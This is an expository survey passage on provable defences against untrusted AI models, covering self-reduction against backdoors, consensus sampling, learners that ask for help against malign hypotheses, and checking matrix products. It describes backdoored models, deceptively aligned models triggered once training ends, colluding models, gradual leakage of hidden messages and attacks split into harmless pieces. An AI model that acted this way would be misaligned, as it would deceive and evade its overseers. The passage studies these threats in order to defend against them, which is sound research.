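In this task, each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input of level k is another string of level at least k + √k. Proving that a string has level k takes k different digital signatures, which nobody can forge, so a party must collect them from samples of the task. Suppose the trainer uses 10,000 samples, which is enough to answer inputs up to about level 10,000. An attacker can start with an easy input and feed the model's answers back into it. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has an input that is too hard for the model, but its level is at most 10,100.

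The defender can answer this input after collecting extra samples in proportion to √10,000, perhaps a few hundred. But it can't recognise the input as an attack, because the attacker encrypts the hard input and half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too. The defender therefore answers every input with the stronger model, without having to decide which ones are attacks.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: unforgeable signatures, encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and short proofs that reveal only that a claim is true. It shows that such a task exists, but not that requests to language models have the same property. The defender succeeds because it has data that wasn't used to build any model the attacker could study. An operator could imitate this by denying attackers access to its strongest model, but this helps only if that model is honest.

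### Does language have the right structure?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models. Language models perform some tasks with the right structure, such as arithmetic, but an operator can use ordinary software for those. No known rule turns the replies to random other requests into a good business plan. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any meaningful random self-reduction.

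Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, queries help no more than random labelled samples, so mitigation takes about as much work as learning from scratch. They also point to a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that queries don't help in general either if a method must work for every possible distribution of inputs. Their own methods avoid this by assuming that inputs are spread evenly over a known set. Real prompts are not spread evenly, and neither are a bank's applicants, whose incomes cluster around typical values.

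Researchers have made more progress on random self-reductions for matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computation in a neural network. In a 2025 talk, Vaikuntanathan reports a method, developed with Or Zamir, that needs only one query to the untrusted multiplier. Such a method could correct errors from faulty hardware or software, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor from a model, because the backdoor is in the numbers being multiplied and correct multiplication would preserve it.

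Vaikuntanathan also suggests that language itself may be a source of structure. A language model's predictions can be arranged in a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every continuation, where each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that opening. Work from 2025 by Moitra and Liu, and by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, found that such tables for production language models are approximately low-rank, apart from a small number of cells. In a low-rank table, every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In one of Vaikuntanathan's examples, a combination of three rows for strings of unrelated words, such as "wearing gathered eyes hide bone", approximates the row for the opening of a story about a boy who loves frogs.

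An operator might use this pattern to work out the reply to a suspicious prompt from the replies to unrelated ones, but several steps are missing. The operator would have to know how to combine those replies without giving the suspect model the suspicious prompt. The unrelated prompts would also have to resemble ordinary ones. Users rarely type strings of random words, so an attacker could corrupt the model's replies to such strings with almost no effect on its performance in normal use.

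The researchers also found the pattern in the outputs of models, whereas the mitigation theorems need it in the correct answers. Another difficulty is that a backdoor could be among the exceptional cells. Replacing every exceptional cell with the value that the pattern predicts would remove such a backdoor, but also any unusual but correct reply.

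## Can several untrusted models be combined into a safer one?

The methods for repairing a single suspect model need a mathematical structure that language may not have. An operator with several models can instead compare them, because a backdoor in one may be absent from the rest. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir, proposes a system that returns only answers that enough of the models would plausibly have given, and otherwise abstains. The operator doesn't have to know which models are safe or recognise a harmful answer.

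### Two models

For each prompt, a language model gives every possible answer a probability and draws one answer at random. Suppose two models give three answers these probabilities, and C is harmful:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The combined system gives each answer with the smaller of its two probabilities. It returns A half the time and B 30% of the time, and never returns C. It abstains in the remaining 20% of cases.

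The abstention rate equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2. This follows because the smaller of two numbers p and q is (p + q − |p − q|)/2. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the smaller ones add up to 1 minus the distance, which is the probability of answering. The abstention rate is therefore 0 when the models are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

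For any set of answers, the combined system is no more likely than either model to give an answer in that set. It is therefore at least as safe as the safer model, whichever that is and whatever counts as harmful.

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which splits the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. In the paper's example, each model recites a different memorised text half the time, and the two otherwise behave alike. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output removes both texts. The method never abstains, because it scales the remaining probabilities up to a total of 1. With the table's numbers, this would mean dividing by 0.8, which could raise the risk of a harmful answer to 1.25 times that of the safer model.

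### The general algorithm

The general version takes k models and two settings. The first, s, is the number of models that the operator assumes are safe, and the second, R, is the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

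If all R attempts fail, the system abstains. With k = 2, s = 1 and R = 1, this reproduces the example above. The system draws A 55% of the time and accepts it with probability 0.5/0.55, so it returns A 50% of the time.

The theorem on risk limits the probability that the system returns a harmful answer to at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any k models, any prompt and any set of harmful answers. Suppose two of three models give a harmful answer one time in a billion and the third always does. With s = 2 and R = 10, the system gives a harmful answer at most one time in 100 million.

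The bound is much less useful if even the safe models often fail. In a 2025 talk on the method, Adam Kalai says that today's models may have a 5% chance of being manipulated into harmful behaviour, and that a bound ten times as high is of little use. He has in mind harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident, such as a hidden vulnerability in a program or a secret message encoded in a picture.

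A second theorem limits how often the system abstains, provided that more than half of the models are safe. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any of them gives. Let Δ be the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. With R attempts, the abstention rate is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R. For three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this is 0.9^R. Ten attempts bring the bound down to 35%, and 44 bring it below 1%. However, 44 attempts also raise the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average.

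Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible. If the method must work whichever s models are safe, no other way of combining the same distributions can lower the abstention rate without raising the worst-case risk.

### Honest majorities

Requiring most of the models to be safe resembles the honest-majority assumption in cryptography, which is one way of limiting collusion. The theorem on risk doesn't need a majority, since one safe model out of two is enough, but a safe majority keeps the system useful. In a pair, a malicious model can assign probability zero to every answer the safe model could give, which makes the system always abstain. A single malicious model can't do this when the other two models out of three are safe, because the two smallest probabilities for any answer must include at least one from a safe model.

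When several parties use a cryptographic protocol to compute a result together, the guarantees similarly depend on whether most of them are honest. If most are, the protocol can guarantee that everyone receives the result. Otherwise, it can still protect the parties' secrets, but dishonest parties may be able to stop the computation.

Honest parties in a protocol follow the same instructions, which define what each should send. This part of the analogy is weaker for models, because two safe models can write different business plans that are equally good. A majority of safe models therefore keeps abstention low only if their answers also overlap.

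### Faults that models share

Both theorems take the number of safe models as given. This may be reasonable for backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s models. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help less against prompts that trick models into ignoring their safety training, because the same prompt often works on many models.

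Even models' ordinary mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become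 more capable.

Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Confidence doesn't reliably expose such errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic's Claude family gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though the sample had only 46 questions and the excess over chance was not clearly significant.

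These studies measure honest mistakes on questions with a few fixed options, so they don't show how often models would share a backdoor or a hidden goal. But they make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies fail independently. If two of three models have learned the same insecure way to write a login page and use it 10% of the time, the bound on risk with s = 2 and R = 10 is 50%, even if the third model never uses it.

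Deceptive alignment could also be a shared fault. If similar training methods give several models the same hidden goal, they might all start misbehaving in response to the same sign that training is over, without communicating. Consensus sampling would then let through any harmful answer to which enough of them assigned a high probability.

### Overlap in long answers

An operator can reduce shared faults by choosing models with different training data and designs, but such models may also agree less on harmless answers. Longer answers make this worse. Suppose an answer contains 200 independent choices between two equally good wordings, and one model chooses the first wording 60% of the time while the other chooses it 40% of the time. Their distributions over complete answers overlap by only about 0.4%. If these are the two safe models out of three, the system needs about 320 attempts to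 lower the upper bound on its probability of abstaining to 50%.

In practice, a model's wording choices are not independent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to keep to a punctuation style once it has started using it, even if it rarely starts with that style. If the two models made the choice once and followed it throughout, they would overlap by 80%. But Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long answers, even between models trained by identical methods. Overlap is easier to achieve in short answers, and Kalai and colleagues suggest yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas as possible uses. Their experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation.

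One proposed way to build models that overlap more is to have several large models each write a short hint for the same small model, which is less capable but unlikely to hide anything in its output. The system would compare the small model's answers under the different hints. Nobody has shown that this keeps enough of the large models' ability to be worthwhile.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a later method from the copyright work, limits how far a model can diverge from a safe one at each token, or word fragment. If the token limits add up to K, the divergence over the whole answer is at most K. This avoids rejecting complete answers, but the operator must know which model is safe. The limit is an average over the answers the system might give, so it doesn't cap the probability of each harmful answer.

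### A version that never abstains

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) change the algorithm so that it always answers. Their version records rejected answers. If every attempt fails, it shortlists the answers that had the best chance of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

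The researchers tested both versions in simulations. They took the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models responding to harmful requests, then altered these probabilities to represent unsafe models. The table shows which kind of model produced the final answer. The last column is what remains after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

| Unsafe models | Version | Safe model | Abstained | Unsafe model |
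|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| A minority | Never abstains | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Never abstains | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Cui and colleagues report a large gain in safety because they measure the share of all requests that end with an answer from a safe model, so the original's abstentions count against it. The new version also does better when only answered requests are counted. With colluding models, 32% of its answers came from unsafe models, compared with about 91% for the original. But across all requests, it returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the original did, which matters if an operator would rather have no answer than a harmful one. The simulation doesn't show how many of these answers were harmful, because an unsafe model can also give a harmless answer.

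The new version's guarantee also has a gap. Its risk bound includes an extra term for cases in which every attempt fails, and Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible when R is large. But the chance that every attempt fails is exactly the original algorithm's abstention rate, which was about 72% even without collusion. When the models agree this little, the optimality theorem implies that a system that always answers must have a higher worst-case risk.

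Cui and colleagues also describe a feedback method that, after an answer proves unsafe, identifies the models that gave it a high probability and excludes them from similar tasks. In simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. The method can't help with harm that nobody recognises afterwards, such as an undetected secret message.

### Access to the probabilities

The algorithm needs the probability that each model assigns to the complete answer, including answers that another model wrote. An operator who runs the models can calculate these probabilities, but many companies don't reveal them to customers. The calculation is harder for models that reason at length before they answer, because the same answer can follow from an enormous number of chains of reasoning. The operator could treat the reasoning as part of the answer, but the models would then overlap even less.

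The operator also cannot safely rely on probabilities that an untrusted supplier reports. Suppose a malicious model always gives one harmful answer, to which the safe model gives a probability of one in a billion. If the supplier falsely reports the same tiny probability for its own model, the two models appear to agree perfectly on that answer. The two-model system then draws the harmful answer half the time and always accepts it. The theorem assumes that the system draws each model's answers from the same distribution it uses to calculate the probabilities, so the operator needs to run the models itself or have proof of how the supplier ran them.

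### Harm across many answers

The theorems bound the risk of a single answer, so the total risk grows with the number of answers. In the example with three models and R = 10, the bound is one harmful answer in 100 million, so a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still give one harmful answer a day on average.

Unsafe models can also leak information gradually. Kalai and colleagues prove that these models' influence on an answer is no greater than if the safe models drew R answers and an adversary chose one or none of them. This choice can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. Over a thousand answers, that could amount to about 430 characters of hidden text.

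A malicious model could also divide an attack into parts, such as pieces of code that are harmless until combined. If the safe models would often write each piece, the system has no basis for rejecting any of them. The operator could treat a whole project as one long answer, but the models would rarely agree on all of it. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to repeated interactions and AI agents. They also exclude harms that appear only across many answers, as when a bank's system unfairly rejects one group of applicants more often than another.

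## Can a learner be kept safe when some of its own hypotheses are malicious?

Consensus sampling compares complete models that an operator already has. A similar comparison can be made inside a single learner that considers many hypotheses about its task. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

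A very general learner might treat every computer program as a hypothesis and halve the prior weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano and others have pointed out that some of these programs may be malign hypotheses, which predict well until a moment when a wrong prediction does harm. For example, a short program could describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that a learner elsewhere relied on their program, they could supply accurate predictions for years so that they could later supply a false one.

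A learner can't identify a malicious hypothesis from evidence gathered before its predictions differ from those of the correct hypothesis. Suppose an AI system learns to handle a company's invoices by imitating a clerk. One hypothesis describes the clerk correctly, and a malicious one makes the same predictions except that it predicts the clerk will pay a certain fraudulent invoice. If the malicious hypothesis starts with twice the weight of the correct one, it still has twice the weight after 10,000 ordinary invoices, because the learner has multiplied both weights by the same numbers.

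Theorems about learners that keep an explicit list of hypotheses don't apply directly to neural networks, which have no such list. In a neural network, the closest counterpart to a malicious hypothesis is what *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer and may have its own objective. The idealised learner is easier to study because its reasoning can be written down exactly.

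### When a few mistakes are affordable

Some standard guarantees hold no matter what most of the hypotheses predict. Suppose each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, and the learner chooses the answer with more total weight, then finds out the right answer. Whenever the learner is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and it can discard them. It never discards the correct hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, because 20 halvings would leave less than a millionth of the weight.

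This is a regret bound. Regret is how much worse a learner does in total than a reference policy, such as the clerk's. Learning theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that average regret per decision approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Nineteen mistakes in a million invoices is an error rate of about 0.002%, and malign hypotheses can't raise it even if they all err together.

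Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. If a wrong payment costs at most $100, the 19 mistakes cost at most $1,900, and the regret bound is all the company needs. In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong payment might bankrupt the company. The bound then offers little protection, because a malign hypothesis can predict correctly until a mistake would do the most damage.

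UK AISI describes the same limit for training that continues while a system is in use. Such training reduces the difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it now receives, but it bounds only average regret, so individual errors can still occur. In its research agenda, the institute asks whether a similar technique could work on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. It also asks how to restrict what a system can do in the small fraction ε of cases that proofs about methods such as debate do not cover.

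Most learning theory assumes that no mistake is permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the standard model of online learning gives actions no permanent effect on the world. Reinforcement learning theory allows lasting effects, but typically assumes that they can all be reversed or that the agent periodically starts afresh. These assumptions matter because small risks accumulate. A learner that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 decisions has low average regret, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

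### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

A learner can avoid some irreversible mistakes by asking for help when its hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a learner of this kind, which imitates a demonstrator, such as the clerk, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory of imitation assumed restarts, which for a self-driving system would mean getting a new car after every crash.

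For each decision, the learner does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives to it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to act instead.
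4. If the demonstrator acts, update the weights. Otherwise leave them unchanged.

Suppose the learner has three hypotheses about the clerk, each with a prior weight of 1/3, and α is 0.01. They give these probabilities to paying an invoice and to holding it back:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary invoice: pay | Ordinary invoice: hold | Fraudulent invoice: pay | Fraudulent invoice: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
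| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the learner keeps all three hypotheses. It pays an ordinary invoice 60% of the time, holds it 10% of the time, and asks the clerk the other 30%. Suppose it asks 20 times, and the clerk pays 18 invoices and holds two. The inaccurate hypothesis then has about 0.5% of the weight, so the learner drops it. Because the other two agree about ordinary invoices, the learner stops asking about them.

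When the fraudulent invoice arrives, the lowest probability is zero for both actions, so the learner is certain to ask. The clerk holds the invoice, and the malign hypothesis loses all its weight. A learner that averaged its hypotheses' predictions by weight would have paid this invoice about half the time.

### What the theorems bound

Let w be the prior weight of the correct hypothesis and |A| the number of possible actions. By the theorem on queries, if we cube the learner's probability of asking for help at each decision and add up the cubes over its whole lifetime, the expected total is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³. Because this bound is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.

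For the three hypotheses, the limit is 2 × 84 × 1,000,000, or 168 million. Each decision on which the learner asks with probability at least 1/2 adds at least 1/8 to the total, so the theorem allows over a billion such decisions. In the example above, the learner needed only about 20 replies to settle how to treat ordinary invoices.

All the guarantees of safe behaviour depend on the learner never dropping the correct hypothesis. The probability of this is at least 1 − α/w, which is 97% in the example. To bring this bound close to 100%, α must be far below w, and the limit on queries then grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. If w is one in a million, the limit for two actions at 99% confidence is about 5 × 10^31 queries.

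In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the learner needed far less help than the theorem allows. It imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it began with about half a million hypotheses about their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, with roughly 12,000 restaurant requests, it asked for help about 487 times on average. The theorem's limit would have been about 2 × 10^50 if the hypotheses began with equal weights. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But none of the hypotheses was malign, since each described fixed tastes and none changed its predictions at a chosen moment.

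The main theorem limits how likely the learner is to cause an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. While the learner keeps the correct hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. But asking for help can raise the total probability of an action. In the example, the learner holds an ordinary invoice 10% of the time by itself and asks the clerk 30% of the time. The clerk holds a tenth of the invoices it asks about, so the total is 13%, compared with 10% if the clerk handled every invoice. Such increases can multiply over many decisions.

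Let p be the probability that the event would happen within t decisions if the demonstrator made them all. Let s be the limit on queries given above, and let z = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens and the learner has never dropped the correct hypothesis is at most

t²s / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³.

The theorem assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to each action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the three hypotheses and 100 decisions, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^−5163.

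For short runs, a cruder argument gives a much better bound. The learner's choices give each action at most the probability the demonstrator would, and the demonstrator's replies add at most that much again, so the probability at most doubles. Over 100 decisions, an event's probability grows by a factor of at most 2^100, or about 10^30. An event with p = 10^−40 stays below about one in a billion. Neither argument covers the 3% chance that the learner drops the correct hypothesis, so the company would need a much smaller α to protect against a rare disaster.

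Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved. The theorems show that a learner can have a guarantee even if it starts out ignorant in an environment where mistakes can't be undone, but the constants are too large to certify a real system.

### The dispute over the prior

Cohen's 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the result as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer inside the learner could accomplish. He did not claim that eliminating mesa-optimizers would be easy in practice.

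The theorems require realizability, which here means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Without it, agreement among the hypotheses can be dangerous. If we remove the correct hypothesis from the example, the malign one will soon be the only one left, and the learner will pay the fraudulent invoice without asking. The post plays down this difficulty, arguing that a computer can be bigger than the person it imitates. But the paper concedes that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts, because a model of a person will never match the person exactly.

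In the comments below the post, Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who researches learning theory for AI alignment, discussed the problem at length. Christiano described a case in which any safe learner must ask a great many questions. On each decision, one of N equally likely hypotheses disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is correct and the majority's choice would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, and each answer typically eliminates only one hypothesis. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for an exact model of a person was probably below one in 2^(10^14), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

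Cohen agreed and added that the bound he had proved was even worse, but he considered the case unrealistic. Most hypotheses that start with more weight than the correct one would make obvious mistakes early on, such as failing to predict the next paragraph a person writes, so the learner could eliminate at least half of them at a time. Eventually the correct hypothesis would compete only with treacherous ones, which err deliberately and rarely. The number of further questions would then depend on its weight relative to theirs, rather than on its tiny share of the original total.

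Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm for predicting yes-or-no answers. It assumes that the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then answers "yes" only if no remaining hypothesis predicts "no", or if the prior weight behind "yes" exceeds the weight behind "no" by more than ε. The same rule applies to "no", with the roles reversed. Otherwise it asks. If the lead is greater than ε, the harmless hypotheses would have given the same answer on their own. The argument also assumes that a learner with only harmless hypotheses would be safe, which Kosoy found plausible but did not prove.

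This learner asks about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, up to a constant factor. At first it asks only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each reply eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each reply still eliminates at least one. If ε is one in 10,000 and δ is one in a million, the learner asks roughly 13 questions and then up to 100 more. Christiano accepted the argument for demonstrators who always give the same answer in the same situation. For those who act partly at random, he expected ε²/δ² questions, while Cohen warned that small probabilities of error can fall towards zero and still add up to infinity.

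The remaining disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it was 2^100 or more. In a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a malign hypothesis would have 2^100 times the weight of the correct one if its description were 100 bits shorter.

The participants described one way a malign hypothesis could be shorter than the correct one. A hypothesis about the physical world has to specify the laws of physics and also where in that world the learner's data come from, which they call the bridge rules. Suppose beings in some other simple universe want to manipulate learners. They would simulate the situations in which a manipulated prediction is most useful to them. The malign hypothesis would then need few extra bits to explain why the learner is in such a situation, whereas the correct hypothesis would need additional bits to single out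 that place in the real world.

Kosoy first argued that a large advantage of this kind would mean we probably live in a simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI risk. She later withdrew this argument and then proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a large allowance for bridge rules, so that a malign one gains nothing by shortening them. Christiano worried that attackers would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that many flaws can't be exploited, because attackers in a universe that fits a flawed prior would tend to share the flaw and so target the wrong learners. Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as any attacker inside its hypotheses, so that it would notice whatever the attacker noticed, but neither he nor Kosoy gave a proof.

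Computation is another obstacle. Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single best hypothesis, and he expected efficient AI systems to run one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to detect disagreement could multiply the computation required by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training a varied population of networks. Another option was to train a second model to predict the opposite of each prediction, then compare how easily the two models learn. Both were ideas for further work. Christiano also questioned whether asking is always safe, since many well-behaved systems might stop and wait for people at the same moment.

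In May 2021, a few months after the post, Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* still described most work on the problem as informal or semi-formal.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference over complete models of the world by having the learner judge whether each input is familiar. In their setting, the learner receives a series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe that the learner never observes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero while the learner asks about a shrinking share of inputs.

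They assume that the mentor's actions carry over to similar inputs, a condition they call local generalization. If the agent faces input x but takes the mentor's action for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that decision differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, they prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. For any agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1. In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning the safe action for one section reveals nothing about the others.

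For example, suppose L is 1, there are 30,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million decisions. In at least 29,000 of the sections, it never learns the safe action and guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess has on average only a one in 120,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million decisions is about 2%.

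The impossibility no longer holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any one region. If an adversary chooses the exact inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how much each one adds to the risk. With a single input feature and a million decisions, the theorem allows about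 100 mistakes that each add about 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

With n features and T decisions, the limit on total regret falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the limit on the share of inputs the agent asks about falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring the same factors, the guarantee weakens quickly as features are added:

| Features | How many times more decisions it takes to halve the limit on regret | Share of inputs the agent may ask about in a million decisions |
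|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10% |
| 10 | about 2 million | 72% |
| 100 | about 3 × 10^60 | 97% |

The limit on mistakes holds even if most policies in the class are malicious, as long as the mentor's own policy is among them, which is again a realizability assumption. A malicious policy can only make the agent do what the mentor did in a similar situation. But a fraudulent invoice may differ from an honest one by a single digit in the account number, so the guarantee is useful only if someone chooses a distance measure that treats two such invoices as far apart. Plaut and colleagues prove that some such assumption about similarity is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent can't succeed even when the class has a finite VC dimension.

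The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it has little value if the mentor is unsafe. It also covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues pose as an open problem whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in a world with irreversible actions, can also learn to earn high rewards without asking its mentor too often.

### When no hypothesis is completely right

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove regret bounds for general agents under more realistic assumptions. Plaut and colleagues cite her 2019 work as one of several earlier approaches that combine Bayesian inference with asking for help. A later part of the agenda, called infra-Bayesianism, addresses the problem that the truth may be too complex for any of the learner's hypotheses to describe.

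An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set.

Suppose a company's buying agent knows that approved suppliers always deliver and that each order from them gains $1. Orders from other suppliers may gain $2 or lose $10, in a pattern too complex for the agent to model. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the outcomes of those orders too, and if all its hypotheses about them are wrong, it has no guarantee. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the approved suppliers and leave the others unspecified. The policy with the best worst case is then to order only from approved suppliers, which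 earns $1 per order whatever the others do. A regret bound for this kind of learner guarantees that it does nearly as well as such a policy in the long run, if the partial description is true.

This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one partial description still has to be true. That description also has to cover what matters for safety. If it allows for the possibility that any available action could lead to disaster, every action has the same worst case and the guarantee provides no protection.

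Infra-Bayesianism doesn't rule out malign hypotheses, because a partial description can also be accurate until an error does harm. Kosoy still proposes that the learner ask when the weights behind different answers are too close, so her proposal depends on the ratio ε/δ. In her exchange with Christiano, she hoped that infra-Bayesianism would help to define a better prior, but said she could not yet specify one fully. She also wanted a theorem that if a learner finds a hypothesis whose reasoning leads to the truth, then the learner also finds the truth. This would make it harder for a malign hypothesis to contain information that the learner had missed. She thought the theorem was plausible but didn't know how to prove it.

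The lack of practical algorithms was still a central gap in 2025. In its research agenda that year, UK AISI calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models. Much of the existing theory concerns idealised learners that consider every possible program, which no computer can do. The institute asks for a way of writing hypotheses that favours simple ones and lets a computer find the best plan, and calculate its regret, in time polynomial in the length of the description. It gives two of Kosoy's proposals from 2022 and 2023 as possible starting points, but says it knows of no prior work on the problem.

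The same agenda includes the question of how abstention affects learning. A system that declines hard questions avoids some errors, but the trainer loses those questions as training examples. Cohen's learner avoids this loss because the demonstrator always supplies an action when asked. This works only for tasks the demonstrator can do, and people want more capable AI systems for many tasks they can't do themselves.

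## Can a stronger model be made to prove that its answers are right?

People who can't do a task may still be able to check the result. If no false answer can pass the check, it doesn't matter whether the model is honest, mistaken or deceptive. The check is useful only if it takes much less work than the task.

### Checking a matrix product

Much of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an untrusted machine returns a matrix C that is correct except for its last number, which is 51 instead of 50.

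To check C, draw a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. The two always agree if C is correct. Here, two of the four possible vectors reveal the error:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
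| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

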